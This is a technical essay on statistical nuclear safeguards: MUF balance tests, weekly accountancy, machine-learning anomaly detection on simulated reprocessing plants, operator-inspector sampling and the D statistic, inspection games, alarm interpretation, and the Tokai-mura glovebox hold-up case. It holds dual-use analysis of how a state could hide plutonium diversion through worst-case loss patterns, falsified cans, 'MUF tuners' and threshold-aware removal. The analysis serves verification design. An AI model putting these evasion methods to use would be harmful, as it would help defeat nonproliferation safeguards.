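Tests that sum balances over time to detect small repeated losses also accumulate innocent losses. In *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972) collected more than 200 past balances and found a small positive average in every group, which they attributed to unmeasured process losses. In one plant, 26 balances averaged +0.22% of the material handled, with a standard deviation of 0.70%. A constant bias of that size raises the false-alarm probability of a test on a single balance from 5% to only about 9%, but if the balances are independent, a test on the sum of all 26 would raise a false alarm 48% of the time.

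Their remedy is to test any balance that exceeds the threshold for measurement error against a second threshold, which allows for the average of past balances. This should remove most alarms not caused by theft. But it also makes theft harder to detect if the theft was already under way when the inspectorate collected the past balances, because the average then includes the stolen amounts.

### One test at the end of the year

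In the early 1970s, Avenhaus and colleagues calculated that taking stock twelve times a year instead of once would reduce the loss detectable with 90% probability from 0.36% of the annual feed to 0.04%. They assumed that the errors in different months were independent, and they let the false-alarm probability for the year rise from 1% to 12%.

Even on those assumptions, a factor of nine looks too high. A direct calculation gives 2.6, or 1.6 if the year's false-alarm probability stays at 1%. The remaining gain comes from assuming that calibration errors change every month and partly cancel. A single test on the whole year's balance would gain more from the same cancellation, a factor of about 3.5.

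In 1981, Avenhaus and the statistician J. Jaech proved that if a thief spreads a loss over the year in the way that is hardest to detect, the best test uses only the year's total, not the intermediate balances.

First, suppose the inspector knew the thief's plan, meaning the list λ of monthly losses. Neyman and Pearson's method would then give the best test, with a detection probability of

Φ(d − z(1 − α)), where d² = λᵀ Σ⁻¹ λ

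The number d measures how far the whole pattern of losses stands out from the noise.

Next, the thief chooses λ to minimize d for a given total M. The minimum is M / σ(year), where σ(year) is the uncertainty of the year's balance. The thief reaches it by making each month's loss proportional to the sum of that month's row in Σ.

Finally, against this particular λ, Neyman and Pearson's best test reduces to a threshold on the plain sum of the monthly MUFs. The intermediate stocktakings cancel in that sum, because each appears once as a closing stock and once as an opening stock, so the inspector could run the same test without them.

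The year's total also gives the same detection probability however the thief splits M, so the inspector does not need to know the plan. In the model plant with 40 kg in stock, the worst pattern for the inspector is a theft of about a quarter of M in the first month, a quarter in the last, and 5% in each month between. The thief uses the measurement errors in the opening and closing stocks to hide the two large thefts, because those are the only stock measurements in the year's balance.

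The result also applies to space, so dividing a plant into smaller balance areas does not help against a thief who takes a little from each. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Shoman reports that Burr and Hamada later showed that frequent balances still don't help when systematic error is included.

This finding was awkward for people building near-real-time systems, but it rests on restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the false-alarm probability is fixed for the whole year, that the thief is patient enough to spread the theft over that year, and that detection in December is as good as detection in February. For separated plutonium, the last assumption conflicts with the IAEA's goal of detecting an abrupt diversion within one month, because a year-end test leaves a January loss unnoticed for eleven months.

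The choice of a year is also arbitrary. By the same proof, a two-year balance is better than two annual ones against a theft spread over two years, and a ten-year balance is better still. Nobody would run safeguards that way, because they would detect losses too late. Closing balances more often allows earlier detection but lowers the probability of detecting such a theft, and the theorem helps to calculate by how much.

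For example, an inspector could divide the year's 5% false-alarm probability equally between a year-end test and a set of monthly tests. In the model plant, the year-end test's chance of catching the gradual loss would fall from 73% to 62%, though the monthly tests would make up some of the difference. That reduction seems reasonable in exchange for catching most sudden losses within a month or so. The Page's tests in the table avoid the reduction when the loss is spread evenly. They can't beat the year-end test against the worst pattern of loss, and Bonner and colleagues give no figures for that case.

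### Weekly balances at an 8,000 kg plant

Operators have tried near-real-time accountancy since a demonstration in the early 1980s at the Allied-General reprocessing plant in South Carolina. At a plant of Rokkasho's size, its usefulness depends mainly on how well the operator can measure the plutonium inside the process.

Suppose the plant runs 50 weeks a year and processes 160 kg in each. A 1% error in the flows would contribute 1.6 kg to each weekly balance. To hold the year's false-alarm probability at 5%, each weekly test needs a threshold of 3.08σ. If flow errors were the only errors, an abrupt loss of 8 kg would be 5σ, and the weekly test would detect it 97% of the time, compared with 6% for the annual balance.

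But each weekly balance also depends on two measurements of the stock. With 40 kg in process, the 6% uncertainty of Rokkasho's inventory system makes each measurement uncertain by 2.4 kg. If the two errors are independent, σ rises to 3.8 kg and the chance of detection falls to 17%. If the instruments make the same error every week, the errors cancel and the chance of detection stays near 97%. The benefit of near-real-time accountancy at such a plant therefore depends on how much of the 6% is random, which cannot be determined from an estimate of the total uncertainty.

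Weekly balances make little difference against a thief who takes material slowly. If the thief removes 8 kg over a year in the way that is hardest to detect, and the calibration errors stay the same all year, no test on these balances has more than a 6% chance of detecting the loss.

### Machine learning and process data

Plants also record tank levels, temperatures, pressures and flow rates. These don't measure plutonium directly, but they are plentiful and often precise. Engineers have tried since the 1980s to use such process data for safeguards, with mixed results. More recently, researchers at Sandia have applied machine learning to these data, using simulated plants because real operating data are scarce and contain no known thefts.

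Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, used an unsupervised method, which needs no examples of theft. They simulated a reprocessing plant that runs 270 days a year and trained neural networks on its normal operation. The alarm comes about in three steps:

1. A network predicts the signal at one point in the plant, such as the amount of caesium-137, from earlier signals nearby. For the separation columns it uses the previous 200 hours.
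2. A second algorithm, called an isolation forest, looks at the prediction errors. It splits the data at random values again and again, and labels a point as abnormal if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.
3. The system raises an alarm if enough recent points are abnormal, for example 30 out of the last 50 hours. The researchers tuned this rule to a 5% false-alarm probability.

Under ideal conditions, the method detected losses better than Page's test on SITMUF. The training data covered 100 simulated operating years, which no real plant can supply, and with fewer years the chance of detecting the harder losses dropped sharply. The data also had no operating disturbances, and when the researchers simulated one, the predictions stayed poor after it had ended. Several alarm rules that all gave 5% false alarms differed by up to 23 percentage points in how often they caught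 the most abrupt loss.

The most important condition was that the technicians had calibrated all sensors against each other, so that every sensor was off by the same percentage. Plants don't normally do this, and without it the method did worse than Page's test and very poorly in most scenarios. The networks compare signals from different places, so if one sensor reads 1% high and the next 2% low, the difference looks like a loss.

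There is a more general reason why measurement error still limits these methods. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, point out that the usual training procedure, which minimises the squared prediction error, amounts to fitting a normal distribution to the plant's ordinary behaviour. Detecting a theft then means detecting that the mean has shifted, the same problem as with MUF. Process data can beat a single balance only if

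(shift in the process signal) / (its σ) > (shift in MUF) / σ-MUF

If a theft moves MUF by two standard deviations, it has to move a tank-level signal by more than two of that signal's own standard deviations for the signal to improve on MUF. Some signals may well meet this condition, since a level gauge can be far more precise than a plutonium assay, but if none do, a better algorithm doesn't help.

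Shoman and Honnold therefore tried supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples of theft and so can use knowledge of what a theft looks like. They simulated a gas centrifuge enrichment plant with 144 signals, divided its operation into 200-hour windows, and trained a network to sort the windows into "normal" and "loss". Three test scenarios each removed one significant quantity, with scenario 1 the easiest to detect and scenario 3 the hardest. Their measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of losses found:

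| Training examples | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | No loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario 1 only | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenario 2 only | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Scenario 3 only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Random large losses, one place at a time | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Random losses everywhere at once | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

A network trained on one kind of theft detected that kind and almost no others. Training on artificial random losses helped a lot, even though they were unrealistic. Scores for the hardest scenario were still modest.

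All the windows in the "no loss" column are normal, so a score of 0.87 there means that the network labelled about 23% of them as losses, and a score of 0.98 means about 4%. A year contains about 44 windows of 200 hours. If errors in different windows were independent, even the 4% rate would give an 83% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and the 23% rate would make one practically certain. The researchers don't claim that the network is ready to raise alarms, and requiring several abnormal windows in a row would reduce the false ones. But that rule would also delay detection and miss some losses, so these scores can't be compared with those of a Page's test whose false-alarm probability is held to 5% a year.

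Bonner and colleagues' table shows how much an inspector who has only the balances gains by knowing the loss pattern. For the gradual loss, the best possible test reaches 82%, against 74% for the pair of Page's tests. A classifier trained on the right pattern can achieve some of that gain. A thief who knows which patterns the inspectorate used for training will choose another one, and the scores of 0.00 to 0.14 for unfamiliar losses suggest that the classifier would then perform poorly. In 2021, Shoman and colleagues expected machine learning to complement the existing accounts for the near future, not replace them.

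## When the operator's figures may be false

The tests described so far assume that the operator's figures are honest measurements with some error. But MUF is calculated from the operator's data, and a state that takes plutonium can also alter those data. Inspectors therefore remeasure a random sample of the operator's items and rely on the operator's figures only if the two sets of measurements agree.

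### Two ways to hide 8 kg

Suppose a plant has a σ of 2 kg and a closing stock of 100 cans of oxide powder, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. At α = 5% the alarm threshold is 3.3 kg. The state wants 8 kg, the contents of four cans.

The state can take four cans and report the 96 that remain. Every figure in the records is then true, and MUF is 8 kg plus the measurement errors. The state hopes the errors will hide the loss. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. It is likely to fail at this plant, where the chance of an alarm is 99%, but likely to succeed at the 8,000 kg plant, where it is 6%.

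Alternatively, the state can empty four cans, refill them with something worthless and report 100 full cans. The books then balance, and the MUF test raises an alarm 5% of the time, as it would if nothing had been taken. Inspectors can find the theft only by measuring the cans. This is called diversion into D, after the D statistic, which compares the operator's measurements with the inspector's.

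A plant with good accounts pushes a diverter towards falsification, while one with poor accounts makes falsification unnecessary.

The operator can falsify flows as well as stocks. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) describes an operator of a reprocessing plant who dilutes some samples of the incoming solution, so that less plutonium seems to arrive, or concentrates samples of the product and waste, so that more seems to leave. But if the plant claims to have shipped 5 kg more product than it did, the area that receives the shipment will be 5 kg short, unless the state falsifies the figures there too.

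The IAEA also warns of "MUF tuners", which are unverified entries that change the balance, such as measured discards, transfers to waste, losses through nuclear decay, and corrections to earlier declarations. If the state has taken four cans, reported 96, and has a MUF of about 8 kg, it can record 6 kg as discarded in waste drums that contain almost no plutonium. This lowers the book inventory by 6 kg and MUF to about 2 kg, below the threshold. A state that knows the threshold can make the entry large enough to bring MUF below it.

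The remedy is to measure the drums, and the instrument need not be very accurate. A counter that is off by 10% can still distinguish a drum with 100 g of plutonium from one with none. The IAEA also monitors how such entries change over time.

### How many cans to measure

If the inspector measures n of N cans, chosen at random, each falsified can escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N. If there are D falsified cans, all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to the tolerated non-detection probability β and solving for n gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

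n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here D is the smallest number of cans the state must falsify to obtain the goal amount, and is unrelated to the D statistic. To get 8 kg from 2 kg cans, the state must empty four, so D is 4. For 90% detection, β is 0.1, and 0.1^(1/4) is 0.562. So n is 100 × 0.438 = 43.8, which the inspector rounds up to 44. An exact count of the possible samples gives a 90.6% chance of picking at least one falsified can with 44 measurements and 89.9% with 43, so the approximation is very good here. The inspector needs 16 cans for the IAEA's medium level of 50% and six for the low level of 20%.

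The state can also take a little from many cans:

| How the state obtains 8 kg | Missing from each falsified can | Cans to measure for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empties 4 cans | 100% | 44 |
| Takes 0.5 kg from each of 16 cans | 25% | 14 |
| Takes 0.16 kg from each of 50 cans | 8% | 5 |

If the state spreads the missing material over more cans, the inspector is more likely to pick a falsified one, but less is missing from each, so she needs a better instrument to notice. Since she doesn't know whether the state took a lot from a few cans or a little from many, she can quickly check whether 44 cans are roughly full, measure 14 of them more carefully, and send samples from five to a laboratory. The IAEA calls this a nested plan, and it keeps the number of expensive measurements low.

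The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every falsified can and never suspects an honest one. If she queries any can where the two measurements differ by more than three standard deviations, she will query an honest can 0.27% of the time. Over 44 independent comparisons, that gives an 11% chance of at least one false discrepancy. One way to avoid this is to use the quick check only for large shortfalls, which it can catch almost every time with hardly any false alarms. According to *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981), planners typically count on it to find shortfalls of at least four to six times the instrument's standard deviation. With a 5% instrument, that is 20 to 30% of the can's contents. Better instruments are used to find smaller shortfalls.

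### The D statistic and the inspector's own balance

The D statistic adds up the differences between the operator's and the inspector's measurements and scales the sum up to the whole stock:

D = (N/n) × (sum of operator's value minus inspector's value over the n cans)

If the operator's figures for ten of 100 cans exceed the inspector's by 0.3 kg in total, D for all 100 cans is 3 kg. Each difference is between two figures for the same can, so it doesn't matter that some cans really contain more than others.

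Suppose the inspector uses a neutron counter that meets the IAEA's target values of 1% random and 0.5% systematic error, or 0.02 kg and 0.01 kg per can, and the operator's errors are small enough to ignore. The standard deviation of D is then

100 × √(0.02²/10 + 0.01²) = 1.18 kg

The threshold at α = 5% is 1.95 kg, so a D of 3 kg raises an alarm. Measuring 44 cans instead of ten would reduce the standard deviation only to 1.04 kg, because measuring more cans does not reduce the systematic error.

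This test is good at detecting small thefts from many cans but bad at detecting a few empty ones. With four empty cans in 100, a sample of ten contains none of them 65% of the time, and D is then only noise. If the sample contains one, D rises by 20 kg. The true chance of an alarm is about 38%, but the usual bell-curve formula, applied to 8 kg and 1.18 kg, gives more than 99.9%.

*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos, explains that falsification itself widens the spread of D, because the result depends on which cans the inspector picks. The distribution can also stop looking like a bell curve. Detection probabilities calculated from the spread expected without falsification can therefore be "far too optimistic".

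A state can also split the theft, hiding 4 kg in MUF and 4 kg in falsified cans, so that neither test covers the whole amount. To counter this, the inspector can draw up her own balance, using her measurements scaled up to the whole stock wherever she has them. The result equals MUF − D, provided that each part of D carries the sign of its term in the balance. Closing stock is subtracted in the balance, so if the operator overstates it by 8 kg, D is −8 kg, and a reported MUF of 0.5 kg becomes an inspector's MUF of 8.5 kg. The average of MUF − D is 8 kg however the state splits the theft.

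Mullen and Reardon point out another advantage of MUF − D. The operator's systematic errors cancel out, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the inspector's systematic errors. An operator therefore can't raise the threshold in this test by exaggerating its own systematic errors. But the inspector has to use the operator's figure for any part of the balance she hasn't measured, and if that figure is false, the error stays in her balance too.

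### Sharing the false-alarm probability

Each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm, just as each additional balance does. If the MUF and D tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. To keep the overall probability at 5%, each test's false-alarm probability must be lowered to 1 − √0.95 = 2.53%, which raises its threshold from 1.645σ to 1.95σ.

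MUF and D are not quite independent, because both use the operator's data. That matters little for false alarms. By a general rule called Bonferroni's inequality, the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so two tests at 2.5% each can't exceed 5%. After closing a balance, the IAEA evaluates five quantities:

- MUF
- the difference between what the sender and the receiver of a shipment measured
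- the operator–inspector difference for each item
- D
- the inspector's own MUF

Five tests, each with a 1% false-alarm probability, would have an overall false-alarm probability between 1% and 5%. In practice, the item-by-item comparisons alone can involve dozens of tests.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic worked out the best division between MUF and D at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. They treated the problem as a contest in which the inspectorate fixes the total α at 5% and divides it between the tests, while the operator divides a theft of 10 kg between the two hiding places. Their example was the Nuclear Fuel Services reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, with a balance every six months and a σ of 4.1 kg. They found that:

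- the correlation between MUF and D is negative, and ignoring it hardly changes the results.
- the inspectorate does nearly as well as possible by giving both tests the same α.
- the operator does best by hiding amounts in proportion to the uncertainties of the two tests, so that each part is the same number of standard deviations.

A calculation with their σ, assuming that D is as uncertain as MUF and independent of it, shows how much the operator gains by splitting the diversion. If the operator hides all 10 kg in MUF, the pair of tests has a 69% chance of raising an alarm. If it hides 5 kg in each place, the chance falls to 41%. A single test on MUF − D that uses the whole 5% false-alarm probability has a 53% chance in both cases. The single test is therefore better against an operator who splits the material evenly, but worse against one who hides it all in one place.

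Avenhaus and Nakicenovic preferred to keep the tests separate because an alarm in one of them immediately gives the inspectorate an idea of where to look for the error, loss or diversion. The IAEA still does both kinds of test. Its *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA, 1982) covers the tests on D, MUF and MUF − D, and includes a table of significance levels for the first two.

Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, estimated how much detection suffers when inspectors can't trust the operator's data. They studied the Allied-General plant and a theft of 8 kg of plutonium in seven days, with α at 5%:

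| Area of the plant | Inspector needs to test only for missing material | Inspector must also test for false data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 94% |
| Chopping and dissolving fuel | 64% | 56% |
| Storage of plutonium solution | 26% | 21% |

The loss in detection probability is only three to eight percentage points, but this assumes that the inspector can measure as well as the operator, or can verify the operator's measurement and use it as her own. If she can do neither, the probability is lower. In the storage area, the amount of plutonium mattered far more than the falsification. Cutting the stock from 9.9 tonnes to 1 tonne would raise the detection probability from 26% to 99%.

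They also proposed sensors on the doors, pipes and other openings of two areas. These sensors would add false alarms, and they expected 0.019 a day in the chopping area, or about seven a year. By comparison, each balance with a 5% false-alarm probability adds an average of only 0.05 false alarms. The sensors had a better than 95% chance of raising at least one alarm during a theft spread over a year, but an alarm is weak evidence of theft if inspectors can't tell it from the seven or so false ones.

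### What a stricter alpha costs

Mullen and Reardon, at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, tested how the choice of α affects a whole inspection plan. They modelled plants that convert low-enriched uranium and make it into fuel, and varied seven inputs across 62 cases:

- the false-alarm probability, from 1% to 10%
- the target non-detection probability, from 1% to 10%
- the amount to detect, from 25 to 125 kg of uranium-235
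- the plant's throughput, from 200 to 600 tonnes of uranium a year
- the accuracy of the operator's measurements
- the accuracy of the inspector's measurements
- the sensitivity of the inspector's quick checks

For each case, they calculated the chance of detecting the diverter's best strategy and the inspection effort in person-days.

Varying α between 1% and 10% made little difference to either result. The inspector's own accuracy affected detection most, followed by the amount to detect and the throughput. In many cases the plan could not reach the target detection probability, because systematic errors were too large for the size of the plant. In those cases, relaxing the target from 99% to 90% reduced the inspection effort by only 15 to 20%.

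This is weaker support for a strict α than it seems. In the single-balance example with a σ of 4 kg, lowering α from 5% to 1% cut the chance of detecting 8 kg from 64% to 37%. The effect looked small in the study partly because other inputs changed the detection probability much more. The detection probability also seemed to drop faster when α was below 1%. One sentence of the report has the direction of the effect wrong, claiming that raising α slightly lowered the probability of detection, "as one would expect", when theory predicts an increase.

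A low α saves effort mainly by reducing the number of investigations, but the effort figures leave this out because Mullen and Reardon counted only routine inspections. They also note that the right α depends on the consequences of an alarm. An inspector deciding whether to remeasure a batch can tolerate more false alarms than the IAEA's Board of Governors can when deciding whether to report a country to the United Nations.

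### Can a diverter stay under the threshold?

A diverter who knows the threshold can't be sure of avoiding an alarm by taking slightly less, because measurement errors can push the measured loss above it. At the plant with 100 cans, someone who takes 3 kg still has a 44% chance of raising an alarm.

An operator who knows the threshold and sees the errors before deciding how much to take can choose an amount that keeps MUF below it. Suppose the operator takes stock, finds that MUF is −0.5 kg, then removes 3.7 kg and reports the lower stock. MUF is now 3.2 kg, just under the threshold of 3.3 kg. The cans contain what the records show, so the inspector's measurements find nothing wrong. To prevent this, inspectors have to attend the stocktaking and record the figures before the operator can act on them. A series of balances just below the threshold would also stand out in a running total.

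Avenhaus and Zamir gave the operator a weaker version of this advantage. In their two-period game, the operator takes part of the material, sees the first period's MUF, and then decides whether to take the rest or stop. In equilibrium, the operator stops if the first MUF is above a limit, which is higher the more material it has already taken. The inspector uses a stricter threshold in the second period if the first MUF was high. Avenhaus and Zamir could solve this game only numerically.

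The inspector has to keep secret which cans she will measure. If the state knew which 44 cans she would open, it could empty four of the other 56 with no risk that the sample would reveal it. Publishing the sample size does not lower the 90% chance of detection, which already assumes that the state chooses the best number of cans to falsify.

### Does publishing alpha help?

Krieger and co-authors, in slides for an IAEA conference, call safeguards effective if legal behaviour is the state's equilibrium strategy.

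If the inspector in the falsified-cans example measures six cans, the chance of detection is 20%. Under Avenhaus and Zamir's payoffs, ignoring the small cost of false alarms, the state then prefers honesty only if it would lose more than four times as much from exposure as it would gain from success. With 16 cans, the loss must exceed the gain, and with 44 it must exceed only a ninth of the gain. A small sample might deter a government that fears sanctions, but 44 cans may not be enough to deter one that expects none.

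Publishing the inspection procedure matters because it commits the inspector to following it. Suppose she keeps it secret and believes that the state is honest. She would then regard every alarm as false and be tempted to raise the threshold. The state can foresee this and would start to divert material. In the resulting equilibrium, the state diverts just often enough to keep her from raising the threshold.

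In the earlier example, M = 8 kg, σ = 4 kg and α = 2.3%. If the inspector loses 1 from a missed diversion, 0.5 from a detected one (because safeguards have still failed to prevent it) and 0.1 from a false alarm, the state diverts 2.7% of the time. If she loses only 0.01 from a false alarm, it diverts 0.27% of the time. The state therefore diverts more often when it knows that the inspectorate is more averse to false alarms, even though α is the same.

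An announced test removes this remaining diversion, as *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* concluded. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, add that the equation for α, and so the threshold, is the same as in the unannounced game if the losses from each outcome don't depend on when it happens. In the example, the inspector's expected loss falls by about nine-tenths, because only false alarms still cause a loss. On this analysis, publishing α helps, provided that the inspector follows up every alarm.

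If she underestimates what the state would gain, however, she may announce a test that is too weak. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter in a book on verification, also questions the simpler models in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because they leave out the interest both sides have in avoiding false alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir's game has a second equilibrium, which they call "open conflict", in which the state always diverts and the inspector always raises an alarm, whatever the measurements. No choice of α gets the players out of it.

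The inspected party can also exploit a fixed limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) proposes monitoring reactors by detecting the antineutrinos they emit, which are very hard to shield. To protect military secrets, the host country may vary the distance between reactor and detector within an agreed range. Because the inspectors must keep false positives below 5%, the host can choose an arrangement that forces them to set a high threshold, which lowers the chance of detection. The paper therefore plans for the host's best choice and the most conservative assumptions. Similarly, the operator of a plutonium plant could keep σ large by using poor instruments or holding large stocks. A published α deters such an operator only if the agreement also limits σ.

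## What an alarm shows, and what happened at five sites

An inspector who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be false, which α alone does not show. With α at 1%, more than nine in ten alarms can be false.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one balance in 1,000 hides a diversion of a stated amount, that α is 1%, and that the test detects that amount 90% of the time. Out of 100,000 balances:

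- 100 hide a diversion, and the test raises an alarm in 90 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the test raises an alarm in 999 of them.

That makes 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or 8.3%. For every real alarm, inspectors investigate eleven false ones. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. If p is the chance of a diversion before anyone sees the balance, the rule is

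chance that an alarm is real = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of a diversion after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by (1 − β)/α. Here the odds start at 1 to 999 and the multiplier is 90, so they end at about 1 to 11. The alarm is strong evidence, but a diversion is still unlikely because it was so unlikely before the alarm.

The multiplier depends on the plant. The next table keeps the starting chance at one in 1,000 and the diversion at 8 kg of plutonium:

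| σ | α | Detection probability | Multiplier | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 kg | 5% | 98% | 20 | 1.9% |
| 2.2 kg | 1% | 90% | 90 | 8.3% |
| 2.2 kg | 0.1% | 71% | 707 | 41% |
| 4 kg | 1% | 37% | 37 | 3.6% |
| 80 kg | 1% | 1.3% | 1.3 | 0.13% |

At the large plant in the bottom row, where accountancy cannot detect the diversion of 8 kg, an alarm raises the chance of such a diversion from 0.10% to 0.13%. An inspector there learns almost nothing from an alarm or from its absence.

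A stricter α makes each alarm more likely to be real, but it also misses more diversions. The 41% in the third row is probably too high, though, because it assumes that the actual false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Occasional bad calibrations can raise a nominal 0.1% to 0.6%, which would reduce the chance that an alarm is real to about 11%.

Nobody knows the starting chance of diversion, so nobody can say what share of the IAEA's alarms are real. But the formula does show how high that chance must be for an alarm to make diversion the more likely explanation. With a multiplier of 90, it must be above 1.1%. An inspector might believe that of a state that has lied about its plants before, but not of most others. This is a decent argument for using the same α everywhere but investigating some alarms harder, although a government whose alarms are investigated harder might see little difference between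 that and being treated as a suspect.

Alarms also differ in strength, and the 8.3% is an average over all of them. At the plant with a σ of 2.2 kg, an α of 1% puts the threshold at 5.1 kg. A MUF of 5.2 kg gives about a 0.7% chance that 8 kg has gone, while a MUF of 8 kg gives about 40%. An inspectorate that records only "alarm" or "no alarm" discards this information.

Repeating the whole test can help a lot if the new measurement errors are independent of the first ones. In that case, 81 of the 90 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones would recur, so 89% of the repeated alarms would be real. But the errors are rarely independent. At the toy plant, nearly all the uncertainty came from the calibration of the instruments that measured receipts and shipments. Inspectors can't remeasure shipments that have left, and weighing the closing stock again doesn't reduce the error in their measurements.

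The calculation so far assumes that every balance contains either a diversion or only measurement error. Real plants also have hold-up, which is material that stays in the equipment. Suppose that in one balance out of 20, another 8 kg of powder has settled in the ducts. The 100,000 balances then produce 90 alarms from diversion, 4,500 from hold-up and 949 from measurement error. Plutonium is missing from the measured stock in 83% of these alarms, but somebody took it in only 1.6% of them.

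### From a significant MUF to a finding

Since most alarms are probably false, the rules leave a lot of room between a large MUF and an accusation. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 sets out most of the steps:

| Step | Paragraph | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the state to clarify or amplify its report | 69 | IAEA staff |
| Check the possible causes of the MUF during routine inspections, with new measurements and samples | 72, 74, 75 | IAEA staff |
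| Consult the state and make a special inspection | 73, 77 | IAEA staff, with the state's agreement to any extra access |
| Call on the state to take an "essential and urgent" action | 18 | The Board of Governors |
| Find that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion | 19 | The Board of Governors |
| Report the matter outside the IAEA | 19 | The Board of Governors |

The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, is made up of representatives of member governments. It acts on what the Director General reports to it, so he also has considerable influence over its decisions.

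**Remeasurement.** Inspectors can do most of the early work under their ordinary rights. At a plutonium plant, the annual ceiling on routine inspection is at least 450 person-days, and the IAEA pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request. Under paragraph 87, inspectors cannot operate the plant or direct its staff, so they have to ask if a glovebox must be cut open to find out what is inside.

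**Classification.** The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency in the accounts, and an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about the state. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the IAEA may determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing". A significant inventory difference from a material balance immediately counts as a possible anomaly, as does refusing an inspector access. The categories guide IAEA staff and have no legal effect on the state.

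**Special inspection.** The IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections inadequate. An inspection is special if it exceeds the routine effort or goes to places that routine inspectors can't access. The IAEA and the state must consult at once, and the state has to agree to any additional access. If the state refuses, the question can go to the Board and then to a tribunal of three arbitrators. That could take many months, so paragraph 18 lets the Board demand urgent action without waiting for the tribunal.

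**A finding by the Board.** Under paragraph 19, the Board only has to find that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not need proof of diversion, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. This puts much of the burden of proof on the state. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, and must consider how much assurance the safeguards have already given. It may then report to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

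The IAEA's 1985 booklet applies the same procedure when "technical or other circumstances" prevent verification. Read literally, that could cover every large reprocessing plant, since no material balance there can exclude the loss of 8 kg. The Board can easily avoid this absurd result, because paragraph 19 tells it to weigh the other safeguards and says only that it "may" report.

No step follows automatically from the one before, and the Board can decline to take the next one even when its own staff think it should. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) asks whether the Board had found South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance in 2004 and 2005 and, if so, why it did not report them to the Security Council. He was head of the IAEA's safeguards department at the time.

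The procedure is also slow. The IAEA usually sends the state its formal statement on a balance, including the MUF, within 60 days after the end of the month in which it verified the stock. For a stocktaking in early March, the statement would be due by the end of May. Cochran argues that the one-month detection goal for separated plutonium leaves too little time even for IAEA staff to write their report and the Board to take it to the Security Council. The published deadlines support his argument, although the agreement doesn't rule out earlier informal contact.

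### Five figures, only two of them MUFs

Most of the following account of the four plutonium cases comes from Lyman's 2005 paper and a paper by Kuperman and colleagues, which quotes the operators and European inspectors. Lyman co-wrote the second paper, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, and both argue that safeguards are inadequate. Their figures are specific enough to check against each other, and differ in one place.

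| Site | Figure | Significant quantities | What the figure compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel plant, Tokai-mura, Japan | 69 kg of plutonium | 8.6 | Books and measured stock (MUF) |
| Reprocessing plant, Tokai-mura, Japan | 206 kg of plutonium | 26 | Plutonium estimated in arriving fuel and plutonium measured |
| Sellafield, United Kingdom | 29.6 kg of plutonium | 3.7 | Books and measured stock (MUF) |
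| THORP plant at Sellafield | 190 kg of plutonium | 24 | Nothing at first; this is the amount that had leaked |
| Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, Iran | 19.8 kg of natural uranium | 0.002 | Operator's declaration and IAEA measurement |

### Plutonium stuck in gloveboxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) at Tokai-mura started up in 1988 and made reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Its staff soon noticed that unusual amounts of powder were sticking inside the gloveboxes. The operator, a Japanese state corporation called PNC, worked with Los Alamos on a detector system that could measure this hold-up from outside the gloveboxes.

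By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. The natural explanation was hold-up, which the detectors were meant to test. But their overall uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg on 69 kg. If that is one standard deviation, a missing 8 kg would be only 0.77 standard deviations, and a test with α at 5% would detect it 19% of the time. So even if the detectors had attributed the whole 69 kg to hold-up, the IAEA could not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

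The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, take the powder out and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC refused, and the stalemate lasted until the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, revealed the discrepancy in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut down the plant, recover the powder and replace equipment. In November 1996, after spending $100 million, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

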